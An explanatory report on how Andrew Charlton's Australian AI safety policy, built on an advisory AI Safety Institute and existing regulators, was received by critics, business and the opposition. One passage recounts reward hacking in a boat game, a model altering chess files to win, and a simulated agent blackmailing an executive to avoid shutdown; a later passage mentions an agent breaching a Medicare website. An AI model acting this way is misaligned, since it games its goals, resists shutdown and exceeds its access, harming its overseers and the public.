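# Reception and criticism of Andrew Charlton's approach to AI safety policy

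## Charlton's role and his case for an institute without a regulator

Andrew Charlton is an Australian Labor politician and one of the main public advocates of the Albanese government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, he has been Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy since 13 May 2025. Through mid-2026 he defended a policy of leaving AI in each part of the economy to the regulator that already covered it (the existing-regulator approach). For example, the medicines regulator would deal with medical AI and the online safety regulator with harmful chatbots. To support these regulators, the government set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside the industry department. The institute tests AI models and gives advice but cannot issue or enforce rules.

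This policy replaced an earlier proposal for binding duties on high-risk AI, and it divided safety advocates, academics, business, unions and the other parties in parliament. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a regulator after all, White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The regulator would oversee the developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

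### A junior minister with a wide brief

Charlton is junior to Tim Ayres, a senator and former union official who is both Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science. The AISI belongs to Ayres's department, whose officials treated him as the senior minister. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of briefings that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom-of-information law, shows that in late November 2025 officials sent Ayres their approach to setting up the AISI, marked for action, and copied in Charlton. In February 2026 they sent Charlton a progress report, marked for information, and copied in Ayres.

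The same order of rank was visible in public. At the press conference that launched the AISI, Ayres made the announcement and took all the questions, while Charlton spoke briefly in between (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). In July 2026, Charlton was one of six ministers who put their names to the five priorities in the Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, but other ministers lead all five.

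Charlton has more influence than an assistant minister usually has. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also made him cabinet secretary, which involves helping to run cabinet business, and gave him responsibility for AI. In *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, the journalist Karen Middleton (2026) describes him as AI's "chief champion within government". He has a doctorate in economics and a background in business, technology and politics. In speeches and interviews, he argues that Australia should build its own AI companies instead of renting the technology from abroad. On 11 August 2025 he met the leading American AI companies in Seattle and San Francisco.

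That meeting came less than four months before the government abandoned the binding duties, and some Labor colleagues had already feared that Charlton's appointment signalled a softer line towards the technology companies. The timing at most suggests that he influenced the decision. Middleton describes differing views inside the government and pressure from several directions, does not attribute the decision to Charlton, and judges that he was never inclined to let the industry do as it liked. His speeches are therefore much better evidence of how the government justified its policy than of who chose it.

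### From mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan

The binding duties were the work of Ed Husic, Minister for Industry and Science until May 2025. In September 2024 he published a proposal for mandatory guardrails, which were ten legal duties for AI in high-risk settings, together with a draft definition of "high-risk". He left open how the duties would get their legal force. *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists three options. Parliament could:

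- add the guardrails to existing regulatory frameworks where needed;
- pass framework legislation that would adapt those existing frameworks across the economy;
- pass a new law for AI alone, covering every sector (a standalone AI Act).

The consultation ran for four weeks, until 4 October 2024. Husic also released a voluntary standard, effective immediately, so that businesses could adopt the same practices before any became mandatory. In November, a Senate committee chaired by the Labor senator Tony Sheldon recommended a single Act. The government put off its decision as an election approached.

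Labor won the election in May 2025, and Husic lost his place in the ministry for factional reasons. Ayres took over the industry portfolio and Charlton became his assistant minister. In mid-2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, called for a pause on the guardrails while the government reviewed existing law for gaps.

Ayres and Charlton announced the AISI on 25 November 2025, honouring a commitment Australia had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 December, the government published its National AI Plan, which aims to capture the opportunities of AI, share the benefits and keep Australians safe. The plan dropped the mandatory guardrails. For safety, the government relied instead on the AISI and existing law, with targeted changes where specific harms required them. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost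 trust in AI adoption* gives 2 June 2026 as the date the AISI became operational.

The government moved back towards legislation six weeks later. On 15 July 2026 Albanese created an Office of AI in his own department and announced the Australian AI Standards, national rules that the government expects to legislate in early 2027. Much of the detail in *AI in Australia's interests*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, concerns large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of their grid connections. The government also promised that artists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training. Computer Weekly reported that the Office of AI would coordinate the design of the standards with Ayres and Charlton. These measures did not give the AISI new powers.

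### What the Institute does, and what it cannot do

Australia's AI Safety Institute (AISI) lists three goals in *About us*: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to support regulators and other agencies as they respond to AI risks and harms, and to shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. In practice, the third goal means joint testing and research with similar bodies abroad.

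Officials told Charlton in the February 2026 briefing that the AISI would be a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, and that it "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers". It cannot compel a company to hand over a model for testing, fine anyone or take a product off the market. It deals with the frontier developers under memorandums of understanding.

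Ministers had first described the institute in stronger terms. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Ayres and Charlton promised an institute with the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which could easily be read as an enforcement role. A week later, the department's *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the National AI Plan, described a narrower role, in which the institute advises existing regulators and they keep the responsibility.

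Charlton describes the resulting system as a chain in which the AISI identifies a risk, allocates it to an agency, and lends that agency technical help if needed. Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays for hospitals starts to miss tumours after a software update. The AISI might learn of the fault from its emerging-risks team, which watches for new capabilities and reports of harm, or from its own technical evaluations. Deciding which agency should handle it is easy in this case, because the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, already oversees AI in medical device software. The AISI's regulatory engagement team passes the information to the TGA. If the TGA lacks people who can work out why the model fails, the AISI's specialists can help.

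From that point, the TGA decides whether the product is safe enough to use and takes any action under the law it already administers, while the AISI tracks the TGA's response. If the TGA finds that the law does not cover the fault, it reports the gap to the AISI, which can advise ministers that the law needs to change. A patient or hospital would probably never deal with the AISI, since it offers no advisory service to the public. A separate body, the National AI Centre, turns the AISI's findings into guidance for business.

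"Allocate" overstates the middle step, because a branch without statutory powers cannot make an agency accept a risk or act on one. It can sort requests, share evidence, track an agency's progress and warn ministers when no agency has taken on a risk. The medical example is also a favourable case, because a regulator with the right expertise already exists. Officials did try to work out in advance who was responsible in less obvious cases, by asking each portfolio to match a common list of AI harms to its own responsibilities. They acknowledged, in instructions released by the Department of Home Affairs, that this first mapping would not capture every government responsibility that touches on AI.

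### The argument against a central authority

Charlton made his case most directly on 5 May 2026 in Parramatta, in western Sydney, at an event hosted by a policy research group to launch a study of public attitudes to AI. The Tech Policy Design Institute's podcast episode *Earning trust* (2026) includes his speech. In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, Charlton told the audience that the government had considered a central AI authority and decided against it. He argued that such a body suits a "vertical", a sector with clear boundaries such as banking or aviation. He called AI a "horizontal", present in every sector, so an AI authority would have to work in every other regulator's field.

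In early 2026, in his *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, Charlton warned of "duplication or abdication". With the X-ray program, for example, deciding how many missed tumours are too many takes clinical knowledge, which the TGA has and a general AI authority would need to build. If both bodies had jurisdiction, the manufacturer might have to answer to each of them on the same question. Or the TGA might leave the software to the AI authority while the AI authority left the medicine to the TGA, and nobody would check the product properly. Charlton's remedy is to tell every regulator that AI is part of its core job and that it cannot pass the responsibility to anyone else.

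Charlton also said at the November 2025 press conference that any rules made that day would "unquestionably be out of date in six months or twelve months' time", and in the keynote he said a single AI Act could be out of date the moment it passed. He argues that new law should therefore follow identified risks, as with the government's moves against "nudify" apps, which produce fake sexual images of real people. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech of 7 July 2026, he denied that this meant fewer rules and called the result "faster rules", applied by regulators who know their sectors.

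The duplication argument works well against a standalone AI Act with its own enforcement agency, but it has little force against the first of Husic's three options, which would have added the guardrails to existing frameworks. The TGA, for example, would not duplicate another regulator's work by enforcing a guardrail on medical software. To reject that option too, Charlton needs the argument about speed, which seems weaker. Parliament can legislate a general duty and leave the technical detail to standards that officials revise as the technology changes. The government has since chosen a similar approach for online harms. Its July 2026 priorities include a digital duty of care, which would require companies to build in safety and act on potential harm before it occurs.

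### Trust, and two kinds of risk

Charlton argues that safety rules help the AI industry grow when they earn public trust. In his *Speech to AFR AI Summit* on 2 June 2026, he told a business audience that a shortage of trust threatened Australia's prospects in AI more than any shortage of talent, capital or energy. He cited a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Only 30 per cent of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and 36 per cent were willing to trust it. He argued that people who distrust a technology will use it less and fight its data centres.

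The figures do show a problem, but they are little help in deciding which institution would fix it. Someone who wanted a regulator with powers could make almost the same speech. If anything, the study Charlton helped to launch in May supports that position, because it found that regulation could unlock adoption, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

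In the July speech, to AI safety researchers and officials in Sydney, he divided the risks into two "horizons". The near horizon covers everyday harms, such as chatbots that are unsafe for children, harmful surveillance of workers, faulty diagnostic tools, and decisions about welfare payments that nobody can explain. Consumer and product regulators have long dealt with problems like these. The far horizon covers frontier risks, including systems that act with little human oversight, the spread of knowledge useful for biological weapons, chatbots that shift the beliefs of millions of people, and above all misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

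Charlton illustrated misalignment with three cases. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI with points in a boat-racing game, and it circled a lagoon collecting points without finishing the race. In 2025 a leading model that was losing to a strong chess program altered the files storing the pieces' positions. In a simulation, an AI agent managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton stressed that the researchers had engineered the situation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He thought the purpose of a testing institute was to find such behaviour while it was still confined to the laboratory.

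The far horizon is harder to fit into Charlton's own scheme. In May he said that the government's approach was to act "when we see real risks". In July he said that the frontier calls for a response to risks "we cannot yet fully evidence", because it may be too late to get ahead of them once the evidence is undeniable. Early testing can produce some of that evidence sooner, but somebody still needs the authority to act on a bad result. The fields of law Charlton listed in the July speech (consumer law, therapeutic goods, workplace safety and online safety) mostly concern products and services in use, and none of them obviously covers a developer that is training a dangerous model. Charlton compared the problem to aviation, saying that unaligned AI should stay out of critical infrastructure just as aircraft do not fly without a certificate of airworthiness. The AISI could test a model and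 report what it found, but it lacked an aviation authority's power to keep an aircraft on the ground by refusing the certificate.

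## Critics who wanted binding AI law

Most of the critics who pressed the government for binding AI law had also asked for an AI safety institute. They welcomed the AISI but objected to getting it without the law. Some wanted a standalone AI Act, others would have accepted several narrower laws, and the AI safety groups cared most about duties on the companies that build the models. The critics usually targeted "the government", "Labor" or Ayres, and named Charlton mostly when responding to one of his speeches.

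### An institute they had asked for

On 14 May 2025, the day after Charlton took office, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety sent Ayres and Charlton an open letter from hundreds of AI experts, public figures and other citizens. The group's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) lists the letter's two demands: a safety institute and an Australian AI Act. Australia's government was the only one that had promised an institute at the Seoul summit but had not yet set one up.

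The group got its institute six months later. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), two University of Queensland researchers welcomed the news but attached conditions. Michael Noetel wanted a leader with enough credibility in Silicon Valley to negotiate with the companies for access. Alexander Saeri wanted a mission centred on risks of severe or catastrophic harm. The AISI has since taken on a broader mission. According to Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), its head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on immediate harms as well as frontier risks.

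The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in Sydney, also welcomed the announcement, and named both Charlton and Ayres. Its co-director Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, thought the AISI would be vital in supplying technical expertise to regulators and agencies. His colleague Nicholas Davis said people would judge it on how well it collaborated and its independence from vested interests. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said "Bravo!"

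Few of these critics expected the AISI to enforce anything. The independent MP Kate Chaney, who had argued for an institute that same month, stressed that such a body "is not a regulator; it supports existing regulators" (Chaney, 2025). She called it a "no-regret" first step. After the National AI Plan dropped the guardrails, the critics focused on the law.

### Whether existing law is enough

By late February 2026 Walsh was much less pleased. In a speech at the National Press Club in Canberra, which Information Age covered, he said AI was causing "fresh harms" that would need "fresh laws". For example, parliament had needed a new law to criminalise the distribution of deepfake nudes. He was angriest about chatbots and mental health. By OpenAI's figures, 1.2 million people a week were sending ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Walsh asked why Australia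 should expect the benefits of AI without the kind of laws other countries were introducing.

The deepfake example supports Charlton's position about as much as Walsh's. Existing law had a gap, but parliament closed it with a narrow offence, which is the kind of lawmaking Charlton favours. The independent senator David Pocock has taken a similar approach. In November 2024, he urged the government in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* to amend the Copyright Act and clarify how it applies to generative AI. A year later, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*, he introduced his own bill to let victims of deepfakes sue for emotional damages.

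In March 2026, two legal academics raised a broader problem that narrow offences do not solve. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) argued in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that AI makes it hard to establish who is legally responsible for a harm. For example, an AI tool might wrongly reject someone's rental application. The rental agent bought the tool from a software firm, which built it on an overseas developer's model, and perhaps none of them can explain the decision. A law against discrimination may well apply, but the applicant still has to work out whom to sue and what went wrong. Australian courts have decided almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law, so lawyers have little precedent to rely on.

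Bello y Villarino and Fraser quoted Charlton's description of "regulatory certainty" as one of the country's "important insurance policies". They doubted that there could be much certainty while courts, agencies and businesses worked out for themselves how to apply existing laws to AI. They acknowledged that a single Act would not be easy, noting that the European Union was struggling to implement the rules on high-risk uses in its AI Act.

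Santow told the television program *Four Corners* in June 2026 that Australia's privacy law was "dangerously out of date" because officials had largely drafted it before the internet, ABC News reported. The government's National AI Plan had cited the country's "robust privacy protections" as an example of existing law that could deal with AI. He thought updating the privacy law was probably the biggest single step the government could take to stop people's personal information being used against them.

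Charlton replied to this kind of criticism in his speech of 7 July 2026. He said regulators would rely on existing laws, "strengthened, where they need to be, with new powers and tougher enforcement", and that this meant "faster rules", not fewer. In effect he conceded that existing law has gaps, which left little to dispute about the form the law should take. Walsh said the same week that passing new laws mattered more than whether parliament did so in one Act or several, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). Charlton could agree with that, but he did not say in the speech which regulators would get new powers, what those powers would be or when they would get them.

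### Whether the rules were faster

Responding to Charlton's speech, Chaney said the government was not moving fast enough for a technology with such far-reaching effects and had taken "a hands-off approach". Charlton rejects that description. In February he had dismissed hands-off regulation as "lazy Liberal laissez-faire", a criticism of the Liberal Party.

Like Walsh, Chaney does not insist on a single Act. On 3 June 2026 she had published a discussion paper with 18 recommendations, after consulting her constituents and 30 experts. Kate Chaney's *Chaney Slams Government Dithering on AI Policy* (2026) groups them under five goals:

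- set up the structures to govern AI;
- capture its opportunities;
- address current harms;
- prepare for emerging risks;
- share the benefits.

One of her priorities is a digital duty of care for technology companies. She also wants the government to consider extending the ban on social media accounts for under-16s to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy. Her other proposals include a tax on AI companies and a program to back research in areas where Australia is strong, such as health and predicting natural disasters. Most of these proposals would fit awkwardly into an AI Act, and her complaint is really that the government had done very little on any of them.

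When Albanese announced the Australian AI Standards on 15 July, Kate Chaney counted two of her 18 recommendations as addressed, those on copyright and data centres. In *Chaney welcomes national approach on AI but says Government is still lagging* (2026), she listed what was missing, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a law on automated decisions in government.

Five days later, Charlton and five other ministers published their AI consumer safety priorities. They undertook to:

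- legislate a digital duty of care;
- consult on a second round of privacy reform;
- pursue AI safety at work through an existing forum of government, employers and unions;
- examine options in consumer law for "surveillance pricing", where a retailer uses AI to set prices by what each customer will pay, and for AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf;
- develop a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies.

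The list covers much of what the critics had asked for, including Santow's privacy reform and Chaney's duty of care. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, had also called for a legislated duty of care the week before, in her response to Charlton's speech. But the ministers promised legislation only for the duty of care. They promised to consult on, pursue, examine or develop the rest, and gave no dates.

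Kate Chaney replied in August that "the devil will be in the detail". In *Chaney dubious about 'devil in the AI detail'* (2026), she said the framework for automated decisions had to be mandatory, with human oversight of high-risk decisions. She had a strong precedent in Robodebt, an automated scheme under which an earlier government unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. In July 2023 a royal commission recommended a legal framework to prevent a recurrence, and three years later the government was promising to develop one.

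Henry Fraser, the Queensland University of Technology researcher who had co-written the March article, found the same pattern across the list, describing the priorities as "mostly old policy initiatives" in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (Fraser, 2026). The government had committed to the digital duty of care in late 2024, and to consulting on further privacy reform that same year. By late November 2026 it had released draft bills on both, as Neely (2026) noted in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, but after two years neither was law.

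That is a poor record for "faster rules", but the alternative was not obviously faster, since Husic's guardrails went through two and a half years of consultation and never reached parliament. Charlton's claim holds up best for narrow offences such as the one on sexual deepfakes. The broad reforms his critics mostly want, to privacy law or platform duties, seem to take years whether or not they are called an "AI Act".

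Fraser also asked whether the policy was coherent. The government's own consultation had found existing laws inadequate, but the government then announced that it would rely on them, and Fraser could find almost no explanation of what had changed. Similarly, a Treasury review found in October 2025 that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI, yet nine months later ministers were listing AI consumer risks as a priority. The second example is less damaging than Fraser suggests. Consumer law might deal well with a faulty chatbot but not with surveillance pricing, and finding such gaps as practices change is roughly how Charlton says his approach should work. The reversal on the guardrails is harder to defend, because the government had already looked for gaps and found them.

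Some of the protections in the ten dropped guardrails have not been replaced. In July 2026, the business leader and community activist Sue Barrett singled out two of them, meaningful human oversight of AI decisions and a right for the people affected to challenge those decisions. She pointed out in Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* (2026) that the July announcement gave people no right to know that a machine had made a decision about them, or to contest it. A privacy rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026 will fill only a small part of this gap. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies when they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. But a statement in a privacy policy doesn't notify a person that a program refused their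 loan, or give them a way to appeal.

### Why the government changed its mind

Husic had planned to put the guardrails into a standalone Act, and he called the government's reversal a 180-degree turn. His explanation, given to *Four Corners* in June 2026, was that "we blinked in the face of Donald Trump". Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws, and Husic said the government "figured we'd duck that fight".

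Ayres denied that the Trump administration had influenced the decision to drop Husic's guardrails. He cited the social media ban for under-16s as proof that the government would regulate big technology companies when it wanted to. The ban does not disprove Husic's claim, which is that the government was already in one fight with Washington and did not want another. But Husic had left the ministry months before the government dropped the guardrails, so he was interpreting a decision he may not have witnessed. Bello y Villarino and Fraser also noted that the decision coincided with the start of Trump's presidency, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced it. Husic did not name Charlton in those remarks.

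The Greens' digital rights spokesperson, Senator David Shoebridge, called the AISI a "toothless tiger" when the National AI Plan came out in December 2025, and said Labor was "choosing corporate profits over community rights", according to Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed*. He compared the institute to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in his view had also come with big promises and "no bite". In July 2026 he made the same complaint about the new Office of AI, saying it would have no statutory powers and amounted to "a single door" in the prime minister's office (Kuang, 2026, *Australia is changing course on AI*).

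The Australian Greens want more than Walsh or Chaney do. Their petition page, *Protect Australians From AI*, calls for a comprehensive AI Act that would stop dangerous systems before their release. It also calls for an immediate halt to new AI data centres until the rules are right. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, wants a law based on human rights and modelled on the European Union's AI Act. Its chair, John Pane, argued that Australia had already tried light-touch rules with the privacy principles it introduced in 2000, and that they had been an "abject failure".

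Barrett cited a ministerial briefing as evidence that business had influence with the government. The briefing shows that Ayres and "his assistant minister", then Charlton, met the chair of the Tech Council of Australia in May 2025. The council argued that existing regulation was sufficient. Barrett acknowledged that the meeting does not prove what decided the outcome, and a new industry minister would be expected to meet the technology lobby. But she said the people whom the guardrails would have protected had no equivalent forum.

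### The advisory board that never met

Critics who doubted that the government wanted outside advice could point to its decision to scrap a planned advisory board. The permanent board was meant to replace a temporary group of 12 independent experts, including Walsh, that Husic's department had used. The government received 275 applications, chose 12 nominees and spent $188,000 on the process before scrapping the board in August 2025. The public learned the details only in February 2026, from documents tabled in parliament. Fraser dates the scrapping to February, probably because it became known then.

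Walsh said in his Press Club speech that the government had ignored "almost all" of the advice he gave in the temporary group, and that he could not see why it would turn down independent advice "given at no cost, and in private". He said he and his former colleagues would now give their advice in public, which ministers would find much more uncomfortable.

The money is trivial by government standards, and nobody can say whether the board would have changed the policy. But the episode makes the AISI's position look worse, because its staff work for the ministers whose policy they might need to criticise. A board of outsiders could have said publicly that existing law was failing. Charlton only partly answered this concern in his July speech, when he mentioned information sessions the department had held in April for unions, industry groups, community advocates and charities. Those sessions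 were about setting up the AISI and did not give independent experts a standing role.

### The companies that build the models

Charlton's replies are weakest against the AI safety groups, because those groups had already accepted most of his argument. In August 2025, the policy charity Good Ancestors published a "stress test" of Australian law. The charity's chief executive, Greg Sadler, is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety. Good Ancestors asked 64 experts in AI and public policy to assess five threats from general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks).

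Large majorities of the experts thought current government measures were inadequate for every threat, including 86 per cent for the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and 80 per cent for AI agents that take actions nobody authorised. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) also reports that the experts rated the misuse of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, as "severe", which meant 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic harm.

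Those damage estimates deserve some caution because they are opinions about events that have not happened, collected by an organisation that campaigns for an AI Act. The legal point does not depend on them. Sadler said nobody disputed that the TGA was the right regulator for AI in medical devices, or the aviation regulator for AI in aircraft. He objected that no regulator was responsible for the general-purpose model underneath. An Australian business that uses such a model cannot see inside it or retrain it. He said making that business responsible for the model's flaws was like telling drivers to install their own airbags.

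Sadler's group therefore wanted an AI Act that would require developers to assess their models' risks and adopt adequate safeguards before release. It was willing to leave the rest to existing regulators, and said both Husic and Ayres were partly right. In a later submission to the Department of Home Affairs, Good Ancestors also proposed requiring frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and their models' test results. It argued that voluntary disclosure was unreliable because companies test in different ways and often do not publish the results.

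Others had raised this idea before. The Gradient Institute, a Sydney research organisation, had told the government in response to an early discussion paper that its proposals failed to address the new public safety risks of frontier models. In November 2024, the Senate committee that called for a single Act wanted its list of high-risk AI to include general-purpose models explicitly, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024).

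Charlton's warning about duplication does not address this point, because no sector regulator covers a company training a general-purpose model. His argument about "faster rules" has the same problem, since he was relying on those regulators to apply them.

An example from the same speech shows the difficulty. Charlton said the AISI and the Gradient Institute were studying what happens when thousands of AI agents from different businesses interact. He compared it to traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in gridlock. He said harm could arise when "no single organisation has done anything wrong" and none can see or control the whole system. It is not clear which agency the AISI would pass such a risk to.

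The consumer safety priorities help a little. Ministers said the digital duty of care would apply to "AI companies", so it might well cover developers that offer chatbots to the public. It seems much less suited to a model still being tested by its developer, or one that helps somebody design a weapon. The government began to address these cases only later in 2026. A consultation paper in September proposed safety conditions for training frontier AI, including a duty to report incidents. In November, after an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, Albanese said developers would have to mitigate major risks and allow independent assessment of their models (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*).

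## Business, unions and the Coalition

The main business groups had feared too much regulation, and in December 2025 they got most of what they wanted. They approved of both the AISI and the decision against an AI Act, but became more guarded in July 2026, when the government announced that it would legislate standards after all. Business groups and the Coalition mostly directed their comments at Albanese, Ayres or "the government", while doubts about Charlton himself came from within his own party.

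### An institute in place of an Act

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, had called for a safety institute before the government announced one. Its *National AI Plan an important step forward* lists the institute among the measures the council had advocated, alongside regulation through existing laws instead of a standalone AI Act. The council's chief executive, Bran Black, said the institute could support safe adoption "without heavy-handed or duplicative regulation".

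Charlton shares Black's worry about duplication. The council and the safety campaigners both wanted the institute, but the campaigners hoped its expertise would support new law, while Black saw it as a reason not to pass much new law.

Innes Willox, chief executive of the Australian Industry Group, an employer association with many members in manufacturing, was pleased that the government shared his view that existing law was "robust enough" to protect people from the "perceived dangers" of AI. In the group's *The pragmatic and impactful National AI Plan should help drive productivity*, he called the AISI a "dynamic safety net" that would keep regulators informed as the technology changed, though regulators would still need laws that let them act on what they learned.

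DIGI, an industry association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, also welcomed both the Plan and the AISI, Cyber Daily reported. Simon Kriss, who runs Sovereign Australia AI, thought the government had "landed in the right place" but warned that the AISI could become a "toothless tiger", the same phrase the Greens used that day. He was concerned that Australia would buy all its AI from overseas developers who cared less about Australian values and laws. His company stands to benefit from that argument, but the AISI does depend on foreign developers agreeing to cooperate.

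The Tech Council of Australia told Ayres in May 2025 that existing regulation was sufficient, but by February 2026 it was asking for more consultation. Smith (2026) reported that its policy director, Lucinda Longcroft, wanted regulatory clarity to encourage investment in data centres and other infrastructure. Only 7 per cent of technology leaders thought Australia was ready to meet future demands from AI. It is reasonable for investors to want clarity, but a well-drafted AI Act could provide it just as well as Charlton's approach.

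Business groups supported using existing law to regulate AI, but not strengthening it for the workplace. The Business Council objected to the Plan's many references to regulating AI in the workplace, and wanted a full analysis of gaps in current protections before any proposal to expand them. It cited a New South Wales bill that would give unions broad access to employers' digital systems, including personal data. In a joint statement, the Australian Industry Group and three other business bodies had also rejected a proposal from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government advisory agency, for central oversight of the transition to AI, saying it would add layers of bureaucracy.

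Charlton had promised to strengthen existing laws where necessary, so business groups that preferred existing regulators to an AI Act could still oppose him when one of those regulators needed a new power.

### Conditions on the July standards

After Albanese announced the Australian AI Standards on 15 July 2026, an ABC interviewer asked Black whether he welcomed mandatory, legislated standards. He said it depended on "what those standards say" (Business Council of Australia, *Chief Executive Bran Black interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*). He was relieved that the government did not seem to be reviving an earlier idea that he said would have required many companies to get approval before introducing AI. His description makes Husic's guardrails sound broader than they were, since the ten duties applied to high-risk settings.

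Black welcomed the new Office of AI. Two days later, in *The AI opportunity Australia needs to take* (Black, 2026), he supported "the concept of Australian standards". He wanted one national standard, as close as possible to international ones, and workplace rules that would "deliver balance, not union demands".

Black's most specific objection was to the government's plan to make large data centres underwrite new power supply. He wanted planners to give priority to projects that did so, without making it compulsory. He warned that strict rules would drive investment away, noting that AirTrunk, an Australian data centre company, had just committed $42 billion to India. AirTrunk made that commitment before Albanese announced the new requirements, so it shows that competition for investment is strong, but not that the rules would drive investment away.

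In the Business Council of Australia's *Doorstop at the University of Sydney*, a journalist asked Black whether spending a year on legislation was too slow. Black suggested that parliament might pass a framework first and officials could then roll out individual standards over time. This is awkward for Charlton because it offers a way around his objection that an AI Act would quickly become outdated, and it came from the head of the country's main big-business lobby.

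Andrew McKellar, chief executive of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, accepted that some standards were necessary for the public to tolerate AI and data centres. In the chamber's *Andrew McKellar interview on Sky News about response to government announcement* (2026), he asked whether the standards would cover the technology, its content and intellectual property, or only the infrastructure. In late August he told Middleton that business was "not against standards" suited to Australia, but was wary of how governments might later reinterpret them.

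McKellar's complaint about changes in policy was better founded. He said the government had already taken "multiple approaches to AI", and in the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *AI opportunity significant, but detail will be critical* (2026) he hoped it would not change its approach again. Charlton had presented his approach as a source of regulatory certainty, but after two changes of direction companies could not be certain what the rules would be a year later. Within four months, the government changed its approach again and announced a regulator for frontier AI.

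In the Australian Industry Group's *AI office should focus on productivity economy wide benefits*, Willox called coordination from the prime minister's department "sensible" but wanted to know whether the government would regulate with a "heavy or hidden hand". He later told Middleton that a single national approach did not have to mean one law that became "the AI arbiter across the country". Charlton had made much the same distinction in May.

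Large technology suppliers sounded more positive than the employer groups. Jane Livesey, president of Microsoft Australia and New Zealand, said a single national framework was "the right way" to spread the benefits, according to Cyber Daily's *The industry reacts*. Microsoft had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government earlier in the year. Ian Dempsey of UiPath, which sells workplace automation, thought standards addressed only half the problem and that businesses also needed people to approve important decisions and see what their AI agents were doing.

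When the government announced the frontier regulator in November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted clear capability requirements for the people who independently assess high-risk models and investigate serious incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked. The society's members would benefit from such requirements, but it was a good question, because the government intended the AISI to carry out the assessments.

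### The Coalition's two complaints

The Coalition agreed with Charlton about the AI Act but criticised the government's handling of AI policy. When Ayres and Charlton announced the AISI in November 2025, the shadow industry minister, Alex Hawke, said it did "not make up for Labor's dithering". He complained of "mixed messages" because Husic was still publicly supporting an Act, and warned that AI must not become a "trojan horse" for unions, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*.

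A week later the National AI Plan confirmed that there would be no Act. Hawke said the Coalition was pleased, having argued for months that an Act would hold back productivity. But in a media release titled *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions*, O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) claimed that unions had written the Plan for themselves. They cited a passage promising unions a "strong voice" in how workplaces design and introduce AI.

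That passage gave unions a role in consultation, not in writing the Plan. The Business Council and the Australian Industry Group had both welcomed the Plan, which rejected the Act that business opposed. The release did not mention Charlton.

In the same release, O'Brien and colleagues made a better criticism, that the treasurer had promised a dedicated analysis of gaps in regulation after an economic roundtable in August 2025, but the Plan described only "ongoing refinement". They also criticised the delay in updating the Privacy Act. Academics who wanted more regulation were making similar complaints. Anyone who relies on existing law needs to know where it falls short, however many new rules they want to add.

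By July 2026 the Coalition was attacking the government for centralising. Before Albanese's speech on 15 July, Opposition Leader Angus Taylor said the prime minister's first reaction was to "just create more bureaucracy". FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reported that Taylor thought the priority should be getting "the very best AI for cyber defence".

He had reason to worry about access because the Trump administration had restricted foreign access to Mythos in June. Mythos is a powerful Anthropic model that could help governments find weaknesses in their own systems. Middleton reported that Australia did not get access until Trump eased the ban.

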